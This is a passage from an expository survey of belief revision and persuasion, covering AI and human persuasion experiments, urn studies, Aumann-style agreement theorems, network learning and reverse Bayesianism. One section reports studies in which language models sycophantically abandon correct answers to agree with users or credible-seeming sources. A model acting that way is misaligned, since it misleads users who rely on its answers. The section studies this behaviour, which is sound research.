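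In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

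### Giving too little weight to what others found

People can also fail to use good information from someone they have every reason to trust. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, asked people to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Every number from 4 to 16 was equally likely. Each participant drew 1, 5 or 9 balls, putting each one back, and a partner did the same from the same urn, so the partner's draws were as informative as the participant's own.

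In the first experiment, 500 people in Chennai, India, took part in person. A perfect guess paid 105 rupees, nearly a third of the average participant's daily earnings, and the payment fell by 15 rupees for each ball the guess was off. Both partners received the same payment, based on one of their guesses chosen at random, so they had good reason to share what they knew. They talked for 48 seconds on average, and 83 per cent of the discussions included some information about draws or guesses.

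Conlon and colleagues measured how much participants changed their guesses for each additional red ball, relative to white, in a set of draws. When participants made two sets of draws themselves, the second set moved their guesses by 0.52 balls. When a partner made the second set and participants learned about it through discussion, the change was 0.24, or 54 per cent less. When the experimenter told participants exactly what the partner had drawn, the change was only 0.07. The best response would have been about 0.72, so participants underused even their own draws.

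| Experiment | How participants learned the partner's draws | Reduction in sensitivity compared with own draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chennai, 500 people | Discussion | 54% |
| | Experimenter relayed them | 87% |
| | Experimenter relayed them, then discussion | 46% |
| Chennai, 292 people | Discussion | 87% |
| | Experimenter relayed them | 58% |
| | Participant watched the partner draw | 41% |
| Online, 4,489 people | Summary on screen | 17% |
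| | Animation of each draw | 19% |
| | Animation, with no action needed for own draws | 4% |

The second experiment was meant to have 800 participants, but the pandemic cut it short. Discussion did better than the experimenter's report in the first experiment and worse in the second, so the results don't show which works better. The differences between treatments in the second experiment could also easily be due to chance. But even when participants sat beside their partner and watched the draws, they still gave them less weight than their own, so distrust can't be the whole explanation.

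The online experiment, with people in the UK and US, suggests that taking action matters. Participants usually clicked a button for each of their own draws, while their partner's draws appeared automatically. When all the draws appeared automatically, the gap shrank to 4 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. A second statistical model, which takes more account of the number of draws, still showed some underweighting.

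Most participants didn't notice that they responded less to their partner's draws than to their own. Of the online participants, 77 per cent said they had treated both sets the same, yet they responded 15 per cent less to their partner's. Doubling the rewards made no difference. Forgetting may explain part of the gap, but people who remembered both sets perfectly still responded about 9 per cent less to their partner's, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

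Everyone in the urn experiments had fresh evidence of their own to weigh against their partner's, while many people who discuss a policy have little. This difference may explain why the experiments seem to conflict with the strong effects of persuasion. It is unclear how far the urn results apply outside the laboratory, where stakes are higher and partners often know each other.

### What language models do with a user's claim

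Language models also have to weigh what they are told against what they learned in training. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees too readily with its user, for example by giving up a correct answer because the user seems to believe a wrong one.

Some updating is reasonable. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in its own answer and 0.2 in the only alternative. If a source that is right 95 per cent of the time gives the alternative, the model's credence in its own answer should fall to 0.17, and it should switch. If the alternative comes instead from a user who is right 60 per cent of the time, the credence should fall only to 0.73, and the model should keep its answer.

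Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. The models adopted wrong answers from users, but did so far more often from apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the source's.

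Users still had more influence than a neutral third party who made the same unsupported claim. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring this extra influence by comparing how far the model's log-odds shift after a user's opinion and after an unnamed person's. Flattery doesn't seem to explain most of the effect. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases.

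They also compared models on a mix of questions, half of which the model had first answered wrongly. On those questions, the added claim supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's 27 per cent. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 per cent. By the usual measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic, but it also ignores most good corrections. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. In smaller open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened useful updating. A test that counts only how often a model gives in to its user will therefore favour models that resist good corrections.

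Models can also be both stubborn and easily swayed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer simply because they had already chosen it. Yet they gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, which Bayes' rule doesn't justify. Newer models may behave differently.

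Relying on sources that seem credible works only if they are credible. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on disagreements among several sources, one of which supported its claim with made-up statistics, such as an impossibly narrow margin of error. The models could reliably spot the fabrication when they saw it alone, but treated it as valid when combining the sources.

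Documents raise the same problem as users. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse on tasks that required knowledge whenever they also had to contradict what they had learned in training. When they had to answer from their own knowledge, they were better at ignoring a misleading passage if it was implausible.

A fixed rule, such as always following the document, fails wherever documents are often wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, instead give a model separate evidence about its own knowledge and about the document, along with a prior probability that documents of that kind are right. The model can then answer or abstain. On their benchmark, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 45.3 with this method, compared with 29.4 with the best existing one. There was no gain on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) likewise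 found, in tests across several languages, that models were easiest to mislead when they had no reliable knowledge of their own.

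## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

In a conversation, both people can change their minds, and each change gives the other person new evidence. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners have a common prior, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. A common prior means that they had the same credences before they received different evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

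The theorem assumes that both people are honest, condition correctly, and know what the other could have learned in each possible state of the world. They don't need to know what evidence the other actually has.

### Alice and Bob take turns

Suppose the world is in one of nine equally likely states, and Alice and Bob want to know whether the true state is in {3, 4}. Alice can tell only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. Bob's groups are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Each knows how the other's groups divide the states. The true state is 1, so Alice's credence in {3, 4} is 1/3 and Bob's is 1/2.

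Each can already work out the other's credence. Alice knows that Bob has {1, 2, 3, 4}, and Bob knows that Alice's credence is 1/3 whether she has {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. They can still disagree because their credences are not common knowledge. Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his credence, because he can't rule out that the state is 4. Alice would then have {4, 5, 6} and could not rule out that Bob had {5, 6, 7, 8} and a credence of 0.

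In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people always reach agreement if they take turns announcing their credences and the number of states is finite.

| Speaker | Credence announced | What it publicly rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
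| Alice | 1/3 | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | Nothing | 1 to 3 |

Neither of them learns anything about the state from the first two announcements, since Bob already knew that it wasn't 7, 8 or 9 and Alice already knew that it wasn't 5 or 6. When Alice then repeats her first answer, Bob learns that the state isn't 4. He can infer this only because she heard his answer before repeating hers.

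Alice and Bob can't get stuck at different credences. Once their announcements stop ruling out states, the remaining states consist of whole groups that Alice can't distinguish within, and her credence is the same number p in each group. Her average credence over all the remaining states is therefore p. By the same reasoning, if Bob's credence is q, his average over those states is q. Because they have the same prior, both averages equal the probability of the claim among those states, so p = q.

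### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that such conversations might take absurdly long, which would explain why honest people go on disagreeing. He proved instead that they can be short. Suppose Alice and Bob want their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They need at most

1/(δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. For example, 64 messages are enough to bring them within 0.25 of each other in at least three cases out of four.

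To see why, let X be the estimate that one of them has just announced, and Y the other's estimate after hearing it. The listener knows X and has other information too, so the average of Y, given X, is X. It follows that

E[Y²] = E[X²] + E[(Y − X)²]

As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is greater than δε². The average squared estimate therefore rises by more than δε² with each message, and it can't exceed 1 because the estimates lie between 0 and 1. The average squared error falls by the same amount each time, so the conversation makes both people more accurate.

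The messages can also be very short. Alice and Bob each need only say whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or close to that of an outsider who had heard the whole conversation. This increases the bound only by a constant factor. In some cases, taking turns to announce estimates requires almost 1/ε² messages, because every message that settles one disagreement creates another.

Ideal reasoners with a common prior would also influence each other far more than people in an argument usually expect to. In an example of Aaronson's, Bob says there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that the chance is 90 per cent. Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, though it might be 85 or 95.

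### Simulating an ideal conversation

An ideal reasoner who is unsure about n yes-or-no facts may have to keep track of 2ⁿ states. Aaronson shows how two limited agents can avoid this by sampling. He assumes they can calculate the quantity under discussion for any given state and can draw random states that fit what either of them might know at the start.

Before the conversation, Alice draws K states that fit her information. For each of them, she draws K states that Bob would then consider possible, and for each of Bob's states, she draws K that she would consider possible. She continues alternating in this way until there is one level of samples for every message. When Bob announces an estimate, she gives more weight to the states where he would have been likely to announce it, then takes a new average.

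Sampling gives only approximate answers. Suppose Alice should say "high" whenever her estimate is above 0.5, and an ideal reasoner's estimate would be 0.5000001. She would need an enormous sample to choose the right word. Aaronson therefore has everyone, including ideal reasoners, add a little random noise to the numbers they announce, which hides small errors. This only doubles the bound on the number of messages. Even an observer with unlimited computing power who saw both agents' information and the full transcript could hardly tell whether the speakers were ideal reasoners.

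Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a fundamental barrier to agreement, because the number of samples does not depend on how much the agents know. But the number grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). A conversation of R messages needs a tree with R levels, and therefore about K^R samples. To stop errors from building up between levels, K must grow exponentially with R². The exponent in the total is then proportional to R³, where R is about 2/(δε²). For agreement within 0.25 in three cases out of four, the bound on the number of samples has roughly seven million digits. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical but expects that others can improve it considerably.

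His conclusion also assumes that drawing each sample takes little computation. If Alice has a six-hundred-digit number and the question is about its prime factors, she would have to factor the number to draw even one sample, just as she would to calculate the answer. The result therefore applies better to people who have observed different facts than to people who have drawn different conclusions from the same facts.

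### Doing without a common prior

Aaronson blames the common prior assumption for the gap between Aumann's theorem and real life. He argues that Sunday school lessons partly set five-year-olds' priors over religions, rather than just giving them evidence to update a shared prior. He adds that we wouldn't predict from anything in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience that people would share a prior.

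The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue the opposite. They say that if two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, perhaps a kindergarten teacher or a gene. People who know that other genes would have given them the opposite opinion have less reason to trust the one they have. Aaronson answers that working out what one would believe with someone else's prior is different from adopting that prior. He thinks there may be more than one rational prior, though not that every prior is rational.

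Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption and asks how many messages N agents, some human and some AI systems, need to agree on M tasks. If no task has more than D possible states, the number needed is at most proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For two agents and one task, this is D + 1/(ε²δ²). The D term comes from finding a common prior, and the second term is similar to Aaronson's bound. D can be very large because it doubles with each yes-or-no fact that matters to the task, so fifty such facts give about 10¹⁵ states.

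In this protocol, the agents narrow down the possibilities until a single prior could have produced all their current opinions, then adopt it. To guarantee that such a prior exists, two agents need at least D + 1 groups of states between them. Alice and Bob start with six groups for their nine states and would need at least ten. The agents may therefore have to exchange very detailed information before they can rely on a common prior. The protocol also assumes that they are then willing to adopt it.

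Nayebi also proves that some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, so the amount of communication must grow with the number of tasks and the number of pairs of agents. The agents in that proof have a common prior, and D does not appear in the bound, so the proof doesn't show that different priors require so much communication. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi's procedure may take exponentially longer.

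### Disagreement about who makes mistakes

Hanson also asked what people disagree about when they share a prior but make mistakes in reasoning. In a 2003 paper he considered "Bayesian wannabes", limited agents who understand what their estimates would be if they had enough computing power. As Aaronson summarises the result, two such agents can agree to disagree about the world only if they also disagree about something that is the same in every state of the world.

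A simple version of the argument shows what that something could be. Suppose Alice and Bob have talked until it is common knowledge that the true state belongs to a certain set, and that Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and Bob at 0.3 throughout that set. Ideal reasoners with Alice's evidence and with Bob's might give different estimates from state to state, but with a common prior both would average the same number over the set, say 0.4. Alice is therefore 0.2 too high on average and Bob 0.1 too low. The gap between them is exactly the difference between their average errors:

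0.6 − 0.3 = 0.2 − (−0.1)

Those average errors are the same whichever state in the set is true, so Alice and Bob can learn nothing about the errors from what they have observed about the weather. If both keep their estimates, they must disagree about whose reasoning is more at fault, and in this sense their disagreement is not about information.

The argument needs the common prior, since without it the two ideal averages could differ without either person having made a mistake. It also treats evidence as irrelevant to anything that is the same in every state. That is true for an ideal reasoner, who would already know the average errors, but a limited reasoner can have private evidence about them, just as an adviser's word can be evidence about whether 8051 is prime. Alice may have checked her calculation twice, or seen Bob make a similar mistake last week. She and Bob could then make progress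 by comparing their workings and track records, although comparing weather reports would not help.

Aaronson points out that Hanson gives no procedure by which wannabes who already agree about everything that is the same in all states could come to agree about the rest. This initial agreement is also a very demanding assumption, because it covers every question in mathematics.

### Calibrated forecasters

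A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days when they give rain a 70 per cent chance. Anyone can check this from the forecaster's record, whereas two people's priors can't be inspected. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of calibration in place of ideal rationality and a common prior.

Suppose a doctor and a computer model forecast whether a treatment will work for one patient after another. For each patient, they take turns giving forecasts until their forecasts are within ε of each other, and later they learn the outcome. The model must be calibrated for each combination of its own forecast and the doctor's previous one. For example, among patients for whom the doctor forecast 0.4 and the model then forecast 0.7, the treatment must have worked for 70 per cent. The doctor must meet the same condition.

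For those patients, moving from 0.4 to 0.7 reduces the average squared error by 0.3², or 0.09. Revising a forecast to resolve a disagreement larger than ε reduces the error by more than ε², and the error can't fall below zero. Over a long enough series of patients, the two therefore agree to within ε in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds for all but a fraction δ of them. This is the same bound as Aaronson's, but it holds however the cases arise, even if someone picks them to mislead the forecasters. The final forecasts are also more accurate than either party's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger gains.

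Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that meets the condition with any partner, but it can't make the doctor calibrated. In another version, each party only names the treatment it would choose instead of stating probabilities, and about 1/(εδ) rounds are enough.

Calibration makes sense only over many cases with known outcomes, so the guarantee doesn't help two people who disagree about a single historical event, or about a theorem that nobody will ever prove or refute.

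### Agreeing on a poor answer

Two people can also agree without using most of what they know. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Alice and Bob each hold a random bit and predict the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each knows only their own bit and so thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. They therefore agree immediately, and announcing more predictions adds nothing, although they would have known the answer if they had told each other their bits.

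The 2025 paper gives a condition under which agreement is also accurate. The condition concerns a class of prediction rules that use both people's information. Whenever some rule in the class does better than a constant forecast, a rule that uses only Alice's information, or only Bob's, must also do better, even if only slightly. The exclusive-or fails this condition because neither bit helps without the other. Linear formulas meet it because if a patient's risk is, for example, a weighted sum of the doctor's information and the model's, at least one of them has information that is useful on its own.

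When two ideal reasoners with a common and correct prior reach agreement, they will therefore be at least about as accurate as the best linear formula that uses all their information. For the exclusive-or, that formula always gives 1/2, so the guarantee is worthless. Limited forecasters can get a similar guarantee if they meet a stricter condition than calibration. The condition is that, for each combination of forecasts, no rule in their own class would have done better than they did.

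Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, aim for good decisions rather than matching opinions. They show that parties can agree and still do much worse than they could together. In a small version of one of their examples, Alice and Bob each hold a random digit and earn a reward for naming the last digit of the sum. The reward is slightly higher when the correct answer is 0. Every answer seems equally likely to each of them, so both immediately choose 0 and never have reason to change. They are right one time in ten, but would always be right if they told each other their digits.

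People who exchange opinions can also agree on the wrong answer for a long time before they reach the right one. Suppose Alice and Bob hold numbers from 1 to 100 that are either equal or differ by one, and each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. Someone who holds 1 gives "equal" a probability of 0.6, since the other number can only be 1 or 2. Someone who holds 40 gives it about 0.43, since the other number could be 39, 40 or 41. If both hold 40, both announce "different". This reveals only that neither holds 1 or 100, so the possible numbers now run from 2 to 99. They keep announcing "different" for 39 rounds and then switch to "equal". They could have settled the question at once by telling each other whether their numbers were odd or even.

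The algorithm of Bedaywi and colleagues looks for short conversations of this kind. If some conversation of c bits achieves a given expected payoff, the algorithm finds one that comes close to it. The number of bits it uses grows exponentially with c, but doesn't depend on how many observations or actions are possible. Unless P = NP, no fast method can avoid such growth when decisions must be perfect.

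For a fixed set of actions, every problem that meets the decision version of the 2025 condition also has a short, useful conversation, so Bedaywi and colleagues assume less about the problem. But their algorithm needs to know the probability of every pair of observations, and its running time grows with the number of things each person might have observed, which doubles with every yes-or-no fact. Aaronson's sampling procedure avoids this growth but still takes an enormous amount of computation.

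### Counting the same evidence twice

In larger groups, an opinion can come back to the person who started it. In 2003, Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel studied people who fail to allow for this repetition, a mistake they called persuasion bias. Suppose a manager talks to ten employees who never talk to each other, and everyone repeatedly averages their own opinion with those they hear. The group ends up giving the manager's first opinion a weight of 35 per cent. If all eleven started with equally good evidence, that opinion should get a weight of only 9 per cent.

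In *Cognitively-constrained learning from neighbors*, Li and Tan (2021) compare people who differ in how well they recognise old information. A naive person treats every report from a neighbour as new evidence. A person of low ability counts only the change since the neighbour's last report. A person of moderate ability works out what the neighbour should report after hearing everyone they both know, and counts only the unexpected part.

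Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl all talk to one another, and Ann receives the only piece of evidence. We can use these rules to count how many times that evidence enters Ann's opinion.

| Rounds of talk | All naive | All of low ability | All of moderate ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 27 | 11 | 1 |

If the evidence is right two times in three, Ann should be 67 per cent confident. If her ability is low, she has counted it eleven times after four rounds and is more than 99.9 per cent confident. An early mistake can grow so quickly this way that it outweighs all the later correct evidence.

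Li and Tan prove that people of moderate reasoning ability learn correctly in networks they call social quilts. These are made of small groups in which everyone talks to everyone, joined like the branches of a tree, so each piece of evidence reaches a group by only one route. In a ring of four people, by contrast, if Ann tells Bob and Dan, and both tell Carl, he may count her evidence twice because he can't tell that both reports came from her. Greater reasoning ability helps only up to a point that depends on the network, since people in the model know only their own neighbours and the links among them.

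Field evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. Li and Tan report two experiments by Arun Chandrasekhar and colleagues, in which 90 per cent of participants in an Indian village and 50 per cent at a Mexican college failed to learn correctly in simple networks. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that education may explain the difference, but villagers and college students differ in many other ways.

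People can double-count evidence and still give each report too little weight, as they did in the urn experiments described earlier. For example, a friend's opinion may influence them too little the first time they hear it and too much by the tenth.

### Discussion among AI models

Since 2023, researchers have also had several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. Researchers assume that all the models in these discussions are trying to find the right answer, unlike in the debates before a judge described earlier. Collina and colleagues suggest that their theory of calibrated conversation might explain why such models reach consensus and become more accurate. However, the models exchange arguments in ordinary language and are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

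A group can be more accurate than its members even without discussion. If five models are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right 84 per cent of the time. The vote is right only 70 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often might. To find out whether discussion helps, researchers therefore need to compare the group's final answers with a vote on its first answers, not with the accuracy of a single model.

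Discussion helps most when one model has found something the others can check, such as the factors of a number, because a vote would ignore that finding if the majority were wrong. But discussion can also do worse than a vote. If two of the five models are wrong and a third abandons its correct answer after reading theirs, the other two see three models disagreeing with them, even though the third has added no new evidence.

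## Receiving an idea one had never considered

People who exchange credences can agree only about claims they have thought of. Two detectives who have never thought of the suspect's twin brother can exchange credences indefinitely without the idea coming up. Once someone mentions it, they have to decide how strongly to believe it and how it affects their other beliefs.

Bayesian conditioning doesn't tell reasoners how to respond to an idea they had never considered. Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.001 that a suspect's twin is guilty, and then learns something that is 1,000 times as likely if the twin is guilty as if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, the credence rises to about one half. If it had started at 0, no evidence could have raised it, because the rule multiplies the old credence. A detective who has never thought of the twin has no credence to multiply. A new idea changes the set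 of possibilities that conditioning works with.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the set of possible states of the world from the actions a person can take and what they think could result. Each state specifies the result of every action. A commuter who can take the train or the bus, and can arrive on time or late, has 2² = 4 states. If they realise that they could also be stranded overnight, there are 3² = 9. If they instead hear about a cycle path, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two according to whether cycling would get them there on time. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call adding possibilities "expansion" and splitting old ones "refinement".

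A discovery can also make people take seriously something they had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. Karni and Vierø treat the link between the bowls and the fever as one the doctors could have conceived of but gave zero credence. Conditioning can't raise that credence either, but here the set of conceivable states stays the same.

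### Keeping some credence for "something else"

A reasoner can keep using ordinary conditioning by including a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", from the start. A detective might give the butler a credence of 0.5, the gardener 0.3 and "someone else" 0.2. When a colleague mentions the twin, the detective can give him part of the 0.2 and leave the other credences unchanged.

A catch-all hypothesis becomes hard to use when evidence arrives before the new idea does. To condition on a footprint, the detective needs the probability of finding it if someone else is guilty, and that depends on who it is. Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic doubt about whether the catch-all has a clear meaning, since "none of the above" makes sense only relative to a full set of possibilities, which the person can't describe. They accept that people can have credences in vague claims, but they deny that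 rationality requires a catch-all for every question. The detective's catch-all is fairly clear, because everyone knows roughly what another suspect would be, but a nineteenth-century physicist would have had far less idea what "some other theory of light" covered.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the catch-all's probability on how often a person has overlooked things before. A builder who met an unforeseen problem in five of the last twenty jobs could put the probability of meeting one on the next job at 0.25, and keep money in reserve. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover results they can't yet imagine, and assign them a utility even though they may not exist.

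### Keeping the old ratios

Reverse Bayesianism, which uses no catch-all, requires that the ratio between the credences in any two old, incompatible hypotheses stay the same when a new one appears. Suppose a detective gives the butler 0.6 and the gardener 0.4, then hears of the twin and gives him 0.2. The other two must share the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion, so the butler gets 0.48 and the gardener 0.32. If the detective later rules out the twin, conditioning restores the original 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule is called reverse Bayesianism.

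Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Before hearing of the twin, a detective who cares only about expected winnings is indifferent between a bet that pays £20 if the butler is guilty and one that pays £30 if the gardener is. Neither bet pays anything if the twin is guilty. Karni and Vierø assume that a new possibility doesn't change anyone's preference between two options that give the same result when it is true. The detective must therefore stay indifferent, so

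20 × P(butler) = 30 × P(gardener)

and the ratio is still 3 to 2.

The rule doesn't determine how much credence the twin should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify where a person's first credences come from either. The comparison is fair, but the receiver still lacks the number they most need. They may have to take it from the person who raised the idea, which brings in all the difficulties of trusting testimony.

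### When a new idea should change the ratio

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new idea is relevant to the comparison between the old hypotheses. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He assigns a probability of 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to the two being just friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, and he assigns this a probability of 0.5.

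If he scales down his old credences in proportion, an affair gets 0.4, friendship without a party gets 0.1, and the party gets the remaining 0.5. But people who plan a party together are presumably friends, so friendship now totals 0.6. The ratio of affair to friendship has changed from 4:1 to 2:3, though the friend who mentioned the party may have no evidence for it and may not even believe it.

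A defender could say that "they are friends" meant something narrower before anyone mentioned a party, and that the old ratio still holds for that narrower claim. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since the man would say he had changed his mind about the same question.

The defence also fails when the new idea only splits old possibilities. Suppose a filmgoer thinks that tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she gives easy dialogue 0.8. If she thinks that 70 per cent of films with easy dialogue are thrillers, and 30 per cent of those with hard dialogue, her credence in a thriller should be

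0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The old ratio was 1 to 1, and there are no new cases to set aside that would bring it back.

Steele and Stefánsson deny that she should have expected a thriller all along just because she already knew about the owner. They argue that she had most of what she needed for the inference, but lacked the idea that connected it. They also reject dividing the change into two steps, with the old ratios holding in the first and changing in the second, because nothing new happens between the steps to justify the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples with a different division. On his view, a theory must describe how the set of possibilities changes before it can specify how credences should extend to the new set.

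Reverse Bayesianism therefore works for new ideas that are irrelevant to the comparison at hand, but the rule includes no way to judge whether an idea is irrelevant, so the receiver has to decide that separately. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since relaxed the theory so that a discovery can also rule out states the person had thought possible.

### Patterns in what one already knows

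A new idea can be about facts the receiver already knows. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) describes Ann, who thinks Russia might start a war with a Western country. Bob asks her for examples of wars between two democracies. She suggests Britain and the United States in 1812, which Bob excludes as a colonial war, and she can't think of another. She concludes that Russia may be less dangerous than she thought. Bob's argument assumes that Russia is a democracy, but he has told her nothing new about any war.

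Ann missed the pattern because she had sorted wars by date and place, never by type of government. Aragones and colleagues compare this with the wheeled suitcase. Everyone knew about wheels and suitcases, so people needed no expertise to appreciate the combination, although thinking of it took originality.

Even someone who has thought of all the relevant categories may fail to find the pattern. Suppose an economist has data on 100 features of many countries and wants the 13 that best predict economic growth. There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 13 features out of 100. A computer that tried ten million combinations a second would need more than 22 years to try them all.

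Aragones and colleagues prove that no shortcut is likely to work in general. In a linear regression, R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that the chosen variables account for. For any target r above 0 and up to 1, it is NP-complete to decide, given a set of data and a number k, whether some k of the variables reach an R² of at least r. But if someone names the k variables, a single regression is enough to check them.

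The proof starts from another NP-complete puzzle, which is to decide whether one can pick from a list of overlapping groups of people so that every person is in exactly one chosen group. Aragones and colleagues turn this puzzle into a table of data. Each person becomes a row where the outcome is 1, and each group becomes a variable that is 1 for its members and 0 for others. If some groups together include each person exactly once, their variables add up to 1 in every row and so predict the outcome perfectly.

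A regression might also fit perfectly without solving the puzzle, for example by counting overlapping groups at half weight. To prevent this, Aragones and colleagues give each group a dummy variable and an extra row, where only the group's own variable and its dummy are 1. The weights on these two must then add up to 1. Since k equals the number of groups, the regression can use only one variable from each pair, and that variable must have a weight of exactly 1. For targets below a perfect fit, they add rows that no variable can predict. A fast method for finding the best variables would therefore also give a fast way to solve the puzzle and every other problem in NP.

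The theorem concerns the worst case and allows the number of variables to grow. If only two of the 100 features matter, the same computer could try all 4,950 pairs in less than a thousandth of a second. Aragones and colleagues also leave open whether a fast method could find variables nearly as good as the best ones. But most people's knowledge is much less tidy than a table of data, so patterns are harder to find than the theorem implies.

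Two people with the same evidence can therefore disagree because each has noticed a different pattern or, even if they know the same patterns, because one prefers a simple rule and the other an accurate one. People who improve their rules one variable at a time may get stuck with a rule that no small change would improve, and the rule they end up with can depend on the one they started with. In such cases, a remark like Bob's may achieve more than exchanging credences, because it shows the other person where to look.

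### Persuading with an interpretation

A speaker can also mislead listeners by giving them an idea they had never considered. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study speakers who offer a model, or account of how the known data came about, but no new data. They assume that a listener who hears several models adopts the one that makes the known data most probable.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed and at first considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If one rate applies to all five companies, the investor's forecast is 4/7, or 57 per cent. The entrepreneur wants a higher forecast and suggests that the success rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Under this model, the forecast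 is 4/5, or 80 per cent.

The probability of the record under each model comes from averaging over the possible success rates. With one constant rate θ it is

∫ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60

If a new rate applies after the second company, the probability is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, or 1/12. We can repeat this calculation for every possible date of a change.

| When the success rate changed | Probability of the record | Forecast for the sixth company |
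|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.7% | 57% |
| After the first company | 2.5% | 67% |
| After the second | 8.3% | 80% |
| After the third | 2.8% | 75% |
| After the fourth | 1.7% | 67% |

The entrepreneur's model fits the record five times as well as the constant rate, so the investor adopts it, even if the constant rate is correct. An ideal reasoner would weigh all the models instead of picking one. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that the rate never changes, and spread the other 10 per cent equally over the four dates, would forecast 61 per cent. They would take into account that the entrepreneur could choose the date after seeing the record.

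### How far an interpretation can move someone

A model that fits the known data well can't move beliefs far. If a model gives the data a probability of p, Bayes' rule can't raise the listener's credence in any state of the world by a factor of more than 1/p, because the data can't have a probability above 1 in any state. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. If the listener thinks players make three out of four, a rival model has to give the successful throw a probability of at least 0.75 to be more convincing, so it can raise the credence that this player is the next LeBron James by at most a third.

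The entrepreneur had much more room to persuade the investor, because the investor's own model gave the record a probability of only 1/60. The exact details of a long, noisy record, such as a history of share prices, are improbable under any honest account. More data can therefore make a listener easier to mislead, because it gives a speaker more accidental patterns to explain.

Competition between speakers doesn't reliably correct this. Each speaker needs a model that fits the record better than their rivals' models do, and the best-fitting model is one under which everything that happened was bound to happen. Under such a model, the record isn't evidence for anything, so the listener returns to what they believed before seeing it.

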